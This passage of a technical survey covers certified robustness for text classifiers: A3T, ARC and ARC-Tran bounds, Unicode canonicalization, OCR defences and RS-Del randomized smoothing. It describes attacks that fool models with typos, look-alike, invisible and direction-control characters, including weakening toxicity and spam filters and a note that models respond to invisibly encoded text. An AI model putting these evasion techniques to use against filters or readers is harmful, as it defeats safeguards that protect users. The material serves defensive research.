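2. Around each of these, it builds a convex region that contains every string the second part could produce from it.
3. It calculates an upper bound on the loss over each region with intervals, and trains the network on the larger of the two.

For example, the search might find that swapping the first two letters of "ky. company wins grant" does the most harm. A3T then bounds the effect of neighbouring-key substitutions on "yk. company wins grant".

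The region is the stretched convex hull of the earlier interval work, extended to any transformation that preserves text length. The stretching factor is now the sum of all the budgets, δ₁ + … + δₙ. In an example from the paper, one transformation replaces a letter with the previous letter of the alphabet and another replaces it with the next. Each may apply once to "cc". If a is 1, b is 2 and so on, "cc" is the point (3, 3), and single edits give (2, 3), (3, 2), (4, 3) and (3, 4). Stretching by 1 + 1 = 2 moves these to (1, 3), (3, 1), (5, 3) and (3, 5). The string "bd", which uses both transformations, is the point (2, 4), halfway between (1, 3) and (3, 5), so the region contains it. But the region also contains "bb" at (2, 2), which would use the first transformation twice, because the sum of the budgets doesn't limit each transformation separately.

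A3T's loss can be above or below the true worst case, because the search may miss harmful strings while the intervals include impossible ones. A3T is therefore a training method and gives no certificates. Zhang and colleagues measured the trained networks' robust accuracy by exhaustive checking.

The team decided by hand which transformations to search and which to bound. They searched swaps, insertions and deletions, and bounded substitutions that replace a character with one from a neighbouring key. One version of A3T uses HotFlip for the search, and the other tries every string that the searched edits allow.

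The table gives accuracies in percent for small character-level convolutional networks. On AG-News, the attacker could make up to two swaps and two neighbouring-key substitutions, all within the first 35 characters of an article. On SST-2, the attacker could make one of each anywhere in the review.

| Training | AG-News clean | AG-News HotFlip | AG-News robust | SST-2 clean | SST-2 HotFlip | SST-2 robust |
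|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.5 | 71.5 | 60.1 | 77.0 | 36.5 | 23.0 |
| Random edits | 87.5 | 75.7 | 68.2 | 75.6 | 47.1 | 28.2 |
| HotFlip | 86.6 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 71.4 | 63.9 | 34.8 |
| A3T with HotFlip | 86.4 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 73.6 | 54.8 | 35.2 |
| A3T with full search | 86.9 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 70.2 | 57.1 | 48.7 |

On AG-News, A3T with full search raised robust accuracy from 60.1% to 86.8% while lowering clean accuracy by only 0.6 points. Training on HotFlip's edits alone reached 84.9% robust accuracy, so most of the gain did not require A3T.

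The gain over HotFlip training is larger on SST-2, at 13.9 points. Ranking the methods by their accuracy against HotFlip would have put HotFlip training first, because those networks were trained to withstand that attack. Even so, 48.7% is a poor result for a task with two labels, where always choosing the more common label would do better.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement on SST-2 comes from the bounds. A3T with HotFlip beat plain HotFlip training by only 0.4 points, and replacing HotFlip with a full search added another 13.5 points. The team did not test a full search without any bounds. When the attacker could delete one character instead of swapping two, A3T with HotFlip had 32.9% robust accuracy, compared with 38.0% for plain HotFlip training.

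The team also tried bounding everything, which was possible because swaps preserve length. This gave 86.9% robust accuracy on AG-News, slightly above A3T, and 47.0% on SST-2. The paper describes the SST-2 result as much lower than either version of A3T, but its table shows 35.2% for the HotFlip version. On SST-2, A3T with full search is therefore better mostly in clean accuracy, which is 11.4 points above the 58.8% from bounding everything.

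Over all nine specifications in the paper, including three with word edits, A3T with full search had a robust accuracy 21.4 points higher on average than normal training and 7.8 points higher than HotFlip training. (The paper gives 20.3 and 6.7, apparently because it lists the gain from 23.0% to 48.7% as 15.7 points instead of 25.7.)

### ARC: a table of network states

A3T's bounds apply only to networks whose first layer is an affine map, so they don't cover recurrent networks. In *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) developed ARC for long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the most common recurrent networks of the time. An LSTM reads a text from left to right and keeps a state, a list of numbers that it updates after each symbol. The state after the last symbol determines the predicted class.

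Many altered versions of a text begin in the same way, and an LSTM is in the same state after reading the same beginning. ARC uses this to avoid repeating work. It sorts the states by two things: how much of the original text the attacker has dealt with, and which transformations the attacker has used so far. Let H(j, U) be the set of states the network can be in after the first j symbols of the original, when U records how often each transformation has been used. There are two ways to reach a state in this set:

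- The attacker leaves symbol j alone. The network was in a state from H(j−1, U) and reads the symbol as it stands.
- A transformation Tₖ replaces the last s symbols, up to and including symbol j. The network was in a state from H(j−s, U − Tₖ), where U − Tₖ has one use fewer of Tₖ, and reads the replacement.

Each set thus depends only on earlier ones, as each cell in the table for computing Levenshtein distance depends on its neighbours. Storing the sets avoids reading shared beginnings again, but the sets can still grow exponentially. ARC therefore keeps one interval for each number in the state, wide enough to cover all the states in the set, and joins the intervals whenever several routes lead to the same set.

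In a toy example, the network's state is a single number that starts at 0. For each letter it reads, the network halves the state and then adds 2 for "c", 4 for "a" or 8 for "t". The attacker may delete one letter of "cat" and swap one pair of neighbouring letters. Each cell below lists the strings the network may have read and the interval for its state.

| Edits used | start | after "c" | after "ca" | after "cat" |
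|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | nothing: 0 | c: 2 | ca: 5 | cat: 10.5 |
| deletion | – | nothing: 0 | a, c: 2 to 4 | at, ct, ca: 5 to 10 |
| swap | – | – | ac: 4 | act, cta: 8.5 to 10 |
| both | – | – | – | ac, ta: 4 to 8 |

The last cell of the deletion row covers two cases. If the attacker has already deleted a letter, the state before the "t" is between 2 and 4, and reading "t" moves it to between 9 and 10. If the attacker deletes the "t" itself, the network stays in state 5, which comes from the cell for "ca" with no edits. Joining the two cases gives a range of 5 to 10. In the swap row, the result for "cta" is computed from the cell two columns back, because a swap replaces two letters. The network is in state 2 after "c", then moves to 9 on reading "t" and to 8.5 on reading "a".

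The join of the last column is 4 to 10.5. If the network answers "animal" whenever the final state is above 3, ARC has proved that the network gives this answer for all eight strings. The proof uses only the intervals, so ARC never has to list the strings.

The proof is valid for two reasons. First, the table covers every permitted string. Edits do not overlap, so any altered text ends in either an untouched symbol or one complete replacement. Removing that ending leaves a shorter altered text that belongs in an earlier cell, and the same argument applies until nothing is left. Second, every interval contains all the states it represents, because the rules for reading a symbol and for joining intervals only add values.

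The table has one column for each symbol and one row for each combination of the transformations' use counts. Two transformations that may each apply up to twice need 3 × 3 = 9 rows whatever the length of the text, so the work grows in proportion to that length. Adding a transformation that may apply up to δ times multiplies the number of rows by δ + 1, so ten transformations that may each apply once need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows.

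Joins make the method fast but less precise. In the toy example, the interval from 5 to 10 contains 7, a state that no string in that cell produces, but this doesn't affect the proof because the network only compares the state with a threshold. Joins can lose more precision when the state has more than one number. Suppose two strings lead to the states (0, 10) and (10, 0), and the classifier checks whether the two numbers add up to more than 5. Both strings pass with a sum of 10. The joined intervals allow each number to be anything from 0 to 10, so the sum could be as low as 0 and the proof fails. The networks in the ARC experiments had states with 100 numbers.

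### Certified accuracy on film reviews

The experiments with ARC used word edits instead of typos. The attacker could delete stop words, duplicate words or replace words with synonyms. The table gives the percentages of SST-2 reviews that LSTMs classified correctly and that ARC certified, next to the robust accuracy found by exhaustive checking. In each column, the attacker could use each of the two named transformations up to twice.

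| Training | Delete, synonym: certified | robust | Duplicate, synonym: certified | robust | Delete, duplicate: certified | robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.6 | 68.9 | 0.5 | 55.1 | 1.2 | 65.2 |
| Random edits | 5.5 | 74.4 | 0.3 | 61.5 | 0.4 | 68.3 |
| HotFlip | 4.3 | 74.6 | 0.0 | 62.0 | 0.0 | 68.7 |
| ARC | 72.5 | 77.0 | 55.4 | 64.0 | 69.4 | 74.6 |

ARC certified almost nothing unless the network had been trained against ARC's bounds. For networks trained in other ways, ARC failed to certify more than half of all reviews because its intervals were too loose, even though exhaustive checking showed that no permitted edit changed the predictions for those reviews. For networks trained with ARC, certified accuracy was 4.5 to 8.6 percentage points below robust accuracy. Training with ARC lowered clean accuracy from 84.6% to between 80.2% and 82.6%.

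The figures for duplicated words and synonyms are slightly pessimistic. According to Zhang's dissertation, the original code also covered some cases with three duplications when the limit was two. The mistake widened the intervals, so it could cause ARC to miss some proofs but could not make a proof invalid.

ARC also works with two variants of the LSTM. Bidirectional LSTMs, which also read the text backwards, reached certified accuracies between 59.8% and 70.9% for the same three specifications. Tree-LSTMs, which combine words according to the grammar of the sentence, reached 17.1% to 30.9%. The Tree-LSTMs had to choose among five degrees of sentiment, and their clean accuracy was only about 46%.

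A specification for film reviews uses more of the language, letting the attacker swap phrases such as "this is" and "it's" or "the movie" and "this film", drop "one of" from "one of the most", double a question mark or exclamation mark, and replace two words with synonyms. ARC certified 74.2% of reviews against any combination of these edits, and exhaustive checking found 77.1% robust.

The team tested the network trained for two duplications and two synonyms while raising both limits from one to five. Certified accuracy fell from 63.7% to 41.7%, and with five of each, the largest perturbation set contained about 10¹⁰ strings. Exhaustive checking was feasible only up to three of each. ARC took 3.6 minutes on average for the entire test set on one graphics processor.

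POPQORN, an earlier method for certifying LSTMs, took 12.7 minutes for a single review, compared with 0.17 seconds for ARC. It calculates tighter bounds for each step of the network than ARC does, and on a normally trained LSTM it certified 28% of 100 reviews against three synonyms, while ARC certified 5%. On a network trained with ARC, ARC certified 67% and POPQORN certified 22%, but POPQORN crashed on 45% of the reviews. POPQORN also had to cover each word's synonyms with a region around the original word, and that region may contain much more than the synonyms.

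The ARC paper reports that its LSTMs are more robust than A3T's convolutional networks. With deletions and synonyms, for example, the LSTMs reached 77.0% robust accuracy, against 70.2% for A3T with HotFlip and 71.2% for A3T with full search. But the LSTMs were already more robust with normal training. Over that baseline, ARC gained 8.1 points on this specification and A3T with full search gained 6.8. With duplications and synonyms, A3T gained 14.8 points and ARC gained 8.9. ARC's main advantage is that it can prove the result for each review.

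The team also combined the two methods by training LSTMs with ARC's bounds for some edits and a search for the rest. In the last comparison, bounding only the duplications raised robust accuracy from 64.0% to 66.7% but lowered certified accuracy from 55.4% to 15.9%. A network that was not trained to keep its bounds narrow for synonyms may resist them well and still be nearly impossible to certify.

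None of these results shows how well ARC would do against typos. Its symbols can in principle be characters, but a character-level LSTM takes several times as many steps as a word-level one to read the same review, and each step can widen the intervals. ARC would also have to account for far more possible edits at each position than a short list of synonyms allows.

### Tighter shapes and transformers

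A verifier can lose less precision by replacing intervals with shapes that keep some of the relations between numbers. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) lists ARC alongside Cert-RNN, which uses zonotopes, regions that can represent two numbers rising and falling together. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, bound each number in an LSTM by linear expressions in earlier numbers and adjust these bounds separately for each input they try to certify. They verified speech classifiers against small changes in the sound signal that leave the input's length fixed. Zhang and colleagues note that ARC could use zonotopes in place of intervals, which would combine such shapes with ARC's handling of insertions and deletions.

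Transformers, the networks behind BERT and nearly all current language models, posed two new problems for ARC. First, a transformer adds a position code to each token's embedding. Deleting "to" from "to the movie" moves "movie" from third place to second, which changes the network's input for "movie" even though the word is the same. Second, a transformer uses attention, so its computation at one position can depend directly on all the tokens before it, while an LSTM uses earlier tokens only through its previous state.

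Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2024), in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, addressed both problems for a single-layer transformer that reads from left to right. For the first, they kept a token's embedding separate from its position code until the position in the altered text was known. ARC's table supplies that position, because the edits used so far determine how many symbols the altered text has gained or lost.

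For the second, they rewrite attention as a step-by-step calculation. Attention produces a weighted average of values, one for each token, which can be updated one token at a time. If the tokens so far have an average of 10 and a total weight of 1, a new token with value 2 and weight 3 changes the average to (1 × 10 + 3 × 2) / 4 = 4. The network then needs to keep only the current average and the total weight, which together serve as the equivalent of an LSTM's state. The team reports high certified accuracy for transformers trained with this method, called ARC-Tran. The equivalence covers only one layer, while BERT has at least twelve.

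Methods for deeper transformers mostly handle numerical changes to the embeddings of a fixed number of tokens. In *GaLileo*, Zhang et al. (a different team) certified radii up to 3.24 times as large as those of an earlier method, including cases where several words change at once. These radii limit how far the embeddings may move and do not cover insertions or deletions, which change the number of tokens. Work on bounding attention continues, for example in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026).

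*NLP Verification* (2024) describes a way to avoid the problem of edits that change a sentence's length. The method generates altered versions of a sentence, including some with randomly inserted, deleted, replaced, swapped or repeated characters, and uses them to define the regions that a verifier checks. A proof for a region holds for every point in it, but a typo that was not among the generated versions may lie outside the region.

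## Unicode canonicalization against look-alike and invisible characters, 2021–2026

The typos discussed so far change what a reader sees. A text can also change without looking different, because Unicode, the standard nearly all computers use for text, often has several ways to encode the same visible characters. Unicode gives each character a number, called a code point, and a font supplies the shape, or glyph, shown on the screen. The Latin "a" is U+0061 and the Cyrillic "а" is U+0430, but most fonts draw them the same way.

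Five features of Unicode can make different strings look the same or nearly the same:

- Look-alikes (homoglyphs or confusables) are distinct characters with similar glyphs, such as the two versions of "a".
- Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space (U+200B), take up no room on the screen.
- Combining marks attach to the character before them. The letter "é" can be one character (U+00E9) or an "e" followed by a combining acute accent (U+0301).
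- Direction controls change the order in which characters appear. They help with text that mixes English and Arabic, for example, but they can also make "4321" appear as "1234".
- Deletion controls such as the backspace can hide the character before them.

Such differences also arise without an attacker. *Data interference* (2025) treats look-alikes as a source of errors in the text collections that linguists study.

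### Damage from one to five hidden changes

*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) reported that look-alike characters made language-processing models much less accurate but affected human readers only mildly or not at all. *Fall of Giants* (2021) identified 24 zero-width characters and used them against commercial text services. Later that year, *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues) compared look-alikes, invisible characters, direction controls and deletion controls on eight models, three of them commercial. The models translated text, detected toxic comments, judged whether one sentence follows from another, found names or recognized emotions.

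Using only the models' outputs, an automatic search made up to five changes to each text. A single change could considerably reduce a model's performance, and three were enough to break most of the models. In one example, a text-direction control character made the digits "4321" appear as "1234" in "Send money to account 1234", but the account number in the French translation was 4321. Replacing the Latin "a" in "paypal" with its Cyrillic look-alike made Google Translate output the Russian word for "father".

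The team also tried to force the models to give particular answers. With five changes, they succeeded in up to 80.0% of trials when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A third of those trials would have succeeded without any change, because the team targeted each of the three possible answers in turn, including the correct one. They succeeded in up to 79.2% of trials for classifying emotions and 90.2% for recognizing names, but a trial with names counted as a success if the model gave the chosen label to any part of the sentence. The team tested only 20 sentences on the commercial translation services because of the cost.

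Boucher and colleagues and *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) both found that hidden changes can also weaken filters for unwanted text.

Swapping in a look-alike is one substitution and adding an invisible character is one insertion, so a certificate for Levenshtein distance 5 would cover five of either. A hidden deletion adds two characters and a reordering adds ten. Five reorderings therefore add 50 characters, and a certificate would need a radius of at least 50 to cover them.

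### A guarantee without an edit limit

A canonicalizer is a function c that rewrites every string in a class to one standard form. Suppose a deterministic classifier g reads only the rewritten text, so that the whole system computes f(x) = g(c(x)). The guarantee then takes two lines to prove:

1. By assumption, c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ in the perturbation set B(x).
2. Therefore f(x′) = g(c(x′)) = g(c(x)) = f(x).

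The proof does not depend on the number of changes, so B(x) can be infinite. For example, if c deletes all zero-width spaces, B(x) can contain every string made by adding them to x. The proof works for any g, including a large model with a subword tokenizer, and needs no bounds or repeated runs. Since the prediction never changes within B(x), certified accuracy equals the system's clean accuracy. Sorting the inner letters of each word, as Jones and colleagues did, gives the same kind of guarantee.

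Invisible characters had no effect on three of the eight models in the *Bad Characters* experiments. Boucher and colleagues suggest that these models' tokenizers may discard such characters, or that the training data may have contained them. If the tokenizers discard the characters, they act as canonicalizers, and the proof explains why even five changes had no effect.

Canonicalization can also extend a certificate for typos. Suppose c deletes some characters and replaces each of the others with exactly one character. A typo in x then changes c(x) by at most one edit, and swapping a character for a look-alike from the same class doesn't change c(x) at all. If g has a certified radius of 2 at c(x), the system withstands any two edits combined with any number of these swaps. The result is weaker if c can expand one character into several. NFKC, a standard procedure, turns one Arabic ligature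 into 18 characters, so a single edit to the original can become many edits to the text that g receives.

### One word in NFC, NFKC and skeleton form

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent strings, such as the two encodings of "é", represent the same abstract characters and should always look the same. Compatibility equivalence is looser and also covers characters that may look different, such as "¼" and "1/4" or a circled 1 and a plain 1.

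Normalization Form C (NFC) converts canonically equivalent strings to the same form. It splits accented letters into base letters and marks, puts the marks in a fixed order, and then combines letters and marks again where Unicode has a single character for them. NFKC also replaces compatibility characters during the first step. NFD and NFKD omit the final recombination.

The skeleton procedure casts a wider net. It comes from the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39, and has five steps:

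1. Put the characters in the order in which they would appear on the screen, and replace any brackets or similar symbols that would appear mirrored.
2. Convert the text to NFD.
3. Delete all characters that Unicode classes as ignorable by default, including the zero-width space.
4. Replace every remaining character with its prototype from a table of look-alikes, confusables.txt. The Cyrillic "с", for instance, becomes a Latin "c".
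5. Convert the result to NFD again.

Two strings count as confusable if they have the same skeleton. The table shows how the three procedures differ in handling five changes an attacker might make to the word "fiancé".

| Change | NFC | NFKC | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| "e" and a combining accent instead of "é" | restores "é" | restores "é" | splits both versions the same way |
| a single ligature character instead of "fi" | no effect | restores "fi" | restores "fi" |
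| a Cyrillic "а" | no effect | no effect | restores the Latin "a" |
| a zero-width space after "n" | no effect | no effect | deletes it |
| an "x" and a backspace after "c" | no effect | no effect | no effect |

NFC undoes one of the changes, NFKC undoes two, and the skeleton undoes four. The backspace is not on Unicode's list of ignorable characters, so a separate step has to carry out the deletion first. The altered word and the original then have the same skeleton.

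The skeleton also merges characters that ordinary readers would want to tell apart. The digit 1 has the same prototype as the lowercase "l", so "A1" and "Al" become identical. The Unicode Consortium likens skeletons to hash codes, which programs use for comparison rather than display, and paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, stresses that the table is meant to detect look-alikes, not to normalize text. A model trained on ordinary English would receive "l" in place of every 1. A canonicalizer for classification could instead map each rare look-alike to its most common counterpart and leave digits and English letters unchanged. Boucher and colleagues suggest this approach but consider the work daunting, given the size of Unicode.

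Combining the procedures takes care because the table, which has about 6,565 entries, disagrees with NFKC on 31 characters that paultendo found. For example, NFKC replaces the long "ſ" with "s", because it is an old form of that letter, while the table replaces it with "f", which it resembles. If an attacker uses "ſ" in place of "f", a program that runs NFKC first will turn it into "s" and fail to restore the "f".

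### Why tables work better here than for typos

No useful canonicalizer can cover every typo. If it gave the same result for any two strings one edit apart, it would give every text the same canonical form, because a series of single edits can turn any string into any other. Robust encodings avoided this by restricting the permitted typos and allowing some sentences to have several codes, but they still lowered clean accuracy.

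Chains of look-alikes cause much less merging than chains of typos. The Coptic letter sima resembles the Greek lunate sigma, which resembles the Latin "c", so all three belong in one class. Because the classes contain characters of similar shape, no chain leads from "at" to "about". Some chains still join characters that are not very alike, and the Unicode Consortium acknowledges that this sometimes makes its test too inclusive. Measuring how similar two characters are would be more precise, but would need more computation and better data.

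A table can also leave nearly all ordinary English text unchanged. NFC and NFKC never alter ASCII, the 128 characters that include the unaccented letters, digits and common punctuation, so adding either form does not reduce clean accuracy on a pure ASCII test set.

### Incomplete tables, fonts and versions

The proof holds for the changes that c undoes. The table determines whether these include every change that looks the same to a reader. In *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, paultendo considers coverage the weak point of the skeleton procedure. A single omission can be enough for an attack, since the attacker can use the missing character repeatedly. A system can instead reject all characters outside an approved list, as the Unicode Consortium recommends for identifiers such as account names, but for general text such a list would also exclude many legitimate messages.

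The number of invisible characters is uncertain. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. Of these, 130 had no visible effect in any of the three, but some of them may become visible in other programs or next to other characters.

Whether characters look alike also depends on the font. A capital "I" and a lowercase "l" look almost the same in some fonts and clearly different in others, and a font designer may give an invisible character a visible glyph. The most common systems often display these characters the same way, however. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* found that look-alike and invisible characters arrived intact by text message and looked the same on Android and iOS.

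Handling direction controls takes more than a table because they affect whole stretches of text. NFC and NFKC leave the stored order alone, while the first step of the skeleton procedure puts the text in the order shown on screen. The standard lets programs skip this step for left-to-right text that has no letters from right-to-left scripts. The sentence with the reversed account number has no such letters, so a program that skipped the step would miss the reversal. A program that relies on the guarantee should run the full step whenever a text contains direction controls.

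Results can differ between versions of Unicode. Since version 4.1, normalizing a string has given the same result in every version that includes all its characters, but an older program may fail to normalize characters added later. Skeletons can change between versions, and the Unicode Consortium requires programs to recompute stored skeletons after an update. Using one fixed version keeps the proof valid because c is then a single function, but it leaves newly discovered look-alikes uncovered.

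### Languages and symbols that need the deleted characters

Some invisible characters carry meaning. A zero-width non-joiner keeps two letters from connecting, and in Persian it can turn the word for "names of" into "a letter". The usual Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" needs a zero-width joiner, which connects characters. Many emoji use the joiner too. The female technologist emoji combines a woman, a joiner and a laptop, so deleting the joiner leaves two separate pictures.

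The skeleton procedure deletes all joiners. For identifiers in these languages, the Unicode Consortium proposes keeping joiners only in contexts where they usually change a word's appearance. This rule still allows some invisible differences. Tamil needs a joiner in only one case, and most other Tamil sequences the rule permits look the same with or without one.

NFKC can also change the meaning of a text. It turns 2⁵ into 25 and removes distinctions between letter styles that mathematicians use for different quantities. The Unicode Consortium therefore warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text and, in its FAQ, recommends it mainly for restricted uses such as identifiers.

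Normalization rules written for a particular script can avoid some of this harm. *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages* (2025) applied such rules to text in 17 languages. They changed up to 6% of the distinct words in a language and slightly reduced the average number of tokens per word.

### Reading the text from an image

A system can avoid tables by rendering the text as an image and reading it with optical character recognition (OCR). If two strings produce identical images, a deterministic OCR program returns the same text for both, so the invariance proof applies. The guarantee does not cover glyphs that are merely similar, because a small difference in the image can change the output.

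Boucher and colleagues tested a defence that renders text as an image and reads it back with OCR. They used 500 sentences that they had altered to mislead an English–French translation model. The defence stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used look-alikes. But OCR sometimes misread unaltered text, which lowered the model's BLEU score by 6.2%. The team also had to resolve control characters before rendering the images.

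Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023), in *When Vision Fails*, defeated optical defences by adding up to five small, visible combining marks to each text. An automatic search chose the marks and their positions. The table shows the results for Microsoft's OCR model TrOCR and three other systems. The chrF score measures how similar a translation is to a human one, and F1 measures the overlap between a model's answers and the correct ones. Higher is better for both.

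| System | Measure | No marks | Five marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrOCR | average edit distance from the correct text | 0 | 12 |
| TrOCR followed by a translation model | chrF | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| Translation model that reads images of text | chrF | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| CANINE, a model that reads code points, answering questions | F1 | 67.6 | 5.0 |

People had little trouble with the marks. Among 194 participants, between 93.3% and 97.9% correctly retyped the altered sentences without them.

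*When Vision Fails* recommends a simple canonicalizer that deletes all characters from U+0300 to U+036F before rendering the text as an image. This range includes every mark in the experiments, but only 112 of the 256 combining marks that the paper counts in Unicode. The deletion can miss an accent if another program has already applied NFC, which may have combined an "e" and its accent into a single "é" outside the range. Converting the text to NFD first solves this problem. The deletion also removes accents that belong in a word, so it is a poor choice for languages in which accents distinguish words.

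### Normalization in current language models

Language models differ in how they normalize text, and the same model can receive different input depending on the software that runs it. Qwen's tokenizer settings specify NFC, according to *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (2026). vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM apply this setting, but llama.cpp and ollama do not. A guarantee that relies on NFC would therefore hold for a Qwen model in the first three programs but could fail in llama.cpp and ollama. Normalization should also come after a program assembles the complete prompt, because joining two normalized strings can produce one that is not normalized, for example if the first ends in "a" and the second begins with a combining accent.

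In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 language models of about one billion parameters each that differed only in their tokenizers. They tested the models on simple questions and on altered versions of those questions. Unicode styling, such as circled letters, did the most damage, reducing accuracy by an average of 53% relative to the plain questions.

The model with the tokenizer from XGLM, a multilingual language model, lost only 11%, which the team attributes to the tokenizer's use of NFKC. The other 13 models lost between 51% and 61%. The one with Qwen's tokenizer lost 57%, as expected, because that tokenizer uses NFC, which leaves styled letters unchanged. If NFKC had restored every question to its plain form, the XGLM version should have lost nothing, so its mappings probably didn't cover some of the styling. The drawback is that a model with XGLM's tokenizer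 cannot faithfully represent or produce styled text.

Larger models were only slightly more robust. Altıntaş and colleagues trained three models of different sizes with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer. Across all the alterations in the benchmark, the average loss was 26% for the models with 300 million and one billion parameters, and 22% for the model with seven billion. Commercial-scale models with far more training did only modestly better.

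*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested five models from two providers and found that the models sometimes responded to text encoded in invisible characters. Neither NFC nor NFKC would reliably prevent this, because both leave many invisible characters in place.

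## Certificates in edit distance from random deletion, 2023

No useful canonicalizer can give a text and all its typos the same standard form. Randomized smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a vote, so a text and its misspelled version only need to produce similar collections of copies. *RS-Del*, which Huang and colleagues first posted in January 2023 and presented at the NeurIPS conference that year, alters inputs by deleting characters or bytes at random. The resulting certificates cover Levenshtein distance and work with any classifier.

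### Voting on noisy copies

A smoothed classifier combines a base classifier, which can be any program that assigns classes, with a random procedure that alters inputs. It predicts the class that the base classifier most often assigns to altered copies of the input. Its confidence, μ, is the probability that the base classifier assigns this class to a random altered copy. If a small change to the input barely changes the distribution of altered copies, it cannot change μ much, even if the base classifier's output varies erratically from copy to copy.

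The method became popular for images. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, added Gaussian noise, an independent random number for every pixel value, with standard deviation σ. With two classes, they proved that the prediction stays the same for all changes smaller than

σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value below which a share μ of the standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and μ = 0.99, this is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. A distance of 1 lets an attacker change one pixel value over its full range, or 100 values by about a tenth of it each. On ImageNet photographs, the team certified 49% of test images at distance 0.5. No other certified defence had worked at that scale.

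The proof uses nothing about the base classifier except μ. Among all classifiers with that confidence at the original image, Cohen and colleagues look for the one with the lowest confidence at the altered image. They find it with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics. For each possible noisy image, one divides its probability as a noisy copy of the altered image by its probability as a noisy copy of the original. The worst classifier gives the winning class to the images with the lowest ratios, until their total probability under the original reaches μ. With Gaussian noise, these images all lie on one side of a flat boundary, which leads to the formula above.

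Gaussian noise doesn't work on text, because adding 0.3 to the letter "d" does not produce a letter. But Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would yield certificates for other perturbation sets.

### Why deletion also covers insertions and substitutions

RS-Del deletes each element of the input (a character, a byte or a larger unit) independently with probability p. If the elements are characters and p = 0.9, "cat" loses all its letters in 72.9% of copies, keeps one letter in 24.3%, keeps two in 2.7% and stays whole in 0.1%.

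Suppose an attacker changes "cat" to "cut". The "a" is missing from 90% of the copies of "cat", and the "u" is missing from 90% of the copies of "cut". In those copies, the remaining text is a random selection from "c" and "t", with the same probabilities for both words. The base classifier therefore receives the same mix of inputs 90% of the time, even though RS-Del only deletes letters. Similarly, if the attacker inserts an "r" to turn "cat" into "cart", the 90% of copies without the "r" have the same distribution as the copies of "cat".

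Huang and colleagues call it a misconception that the random alterations must match the attacker's edits. The altered copies of two neighbouring inputs only have to be statistically close. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *AdaptDel* that deletion turns texts of different lengths into the same shorter strings. Deletion also shortens the base classifier's input.

### The longest common subsequence argument

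The Neyman–Pearson approach is impractical for random deletion. It would require the probability of every shortened string under both the original and the altered text, and these probabilities depend on how many ways each string can be produced. For example, "ab" arises in two ways from "aab" but in only one from "aba". The ratio between the two probabilities also varies from one altered text to another, and the certificate must hold for the worst one in the edit ball.

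Huang and colleagues settled for a simpler bound. A subsequence of a text is any string that can be made by deleting characters from it. Let x be the text to certify, x′ an altered version and z a longest common subsequence of the two. Let a be the number of characters of x outside z, and b the number of characters of x′ outside z. For "survey" and "surgery", z is "surey", so a = 1 (the "v") and b = 2 (the "g" and the second "r").

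If y is the class predicted for x, the argument has three steps:

1. With probability p^a, all the characters of x outside z disappear, which leaves a randomly shortened copy of z. Let c be the share of these copies that the base classifier assigns to y.
2. The remaining copies of x have probability 1 − p^a. At most, all of them are assigned to y, so μ ≤ p^a c + 1 − p^a. Rearranging gives p^a c ≥ μ − 1 + p^a.
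3. With probability p^b, all the characters of x′ outside z disappear. This again leaves a randomly shortened copy of z, with the same share c for class y. The other copies of x′ may all go to different classes, so the confidence μ′ in y at x′ is at least p^b c.

Combining the last two steps gives

μ′ ≥ p^(b−a) (μ − 1 + p^a).

With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95 at "survey", the confidence at "surgery" is at least 0.9 × (0.95 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.765. With two classes and majority voting, the prediction cannot change.

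The general bound is loose because it assumes the worst case for all copies that do not come from z. For some inputs, though, it cannot be improved. Suppose a base classifier outputs "animal" unless the text contains a "u". Its confidence is 1 at "cat" and 0.9 at "cut", because the "u" is deleted with probability 0.9. The bound at "cut" is 1 − 1 + 0.9 = 0.9, which equals the actual confidence.

### From the bound to a certified radius

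A certificate has to cover every text within r edits of x. Suppose an attacker makes S substitutions, I insertions and D deletions. The untouched characters form a common subsequence, which is enough for the argument even if a longer one exists. Each substitution adds one character to both a and b, each insertion adds one to b, and each deletion adds one to a. The bound becomes

μ′ ≥ p^(I−D) (μ − 1 + p^(S+D)).

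For a given number of edits, this value is lowest when all of them are substitutions. With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, one substitution can lower the confidence to 0.85, one insertion to 0.855 and one deletion to 0.944. The confidence anywhere in the edit ball of radius r is therefore at least

μ − 1 + p^r.

Let ν be the confidence that the class needs to win, which is 1/2 when two classes compete on equal terms. The prediction stays the same as long as μ − 1 + p^r ≥ ν. Solving for r gives the certified radius,

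⌊log(1 + ν − μ) / log p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down.

For p = 0.995, μ = 0.99 and ν = 1/2, the quotient is log 0.51 / log 0.995 = 134.3, so the certified radius is 134. The bound on the confidence is 50.1% after 134 edits and 49.8% after 135.

Attackers who can make only some kinds of edit are easier to certify against:

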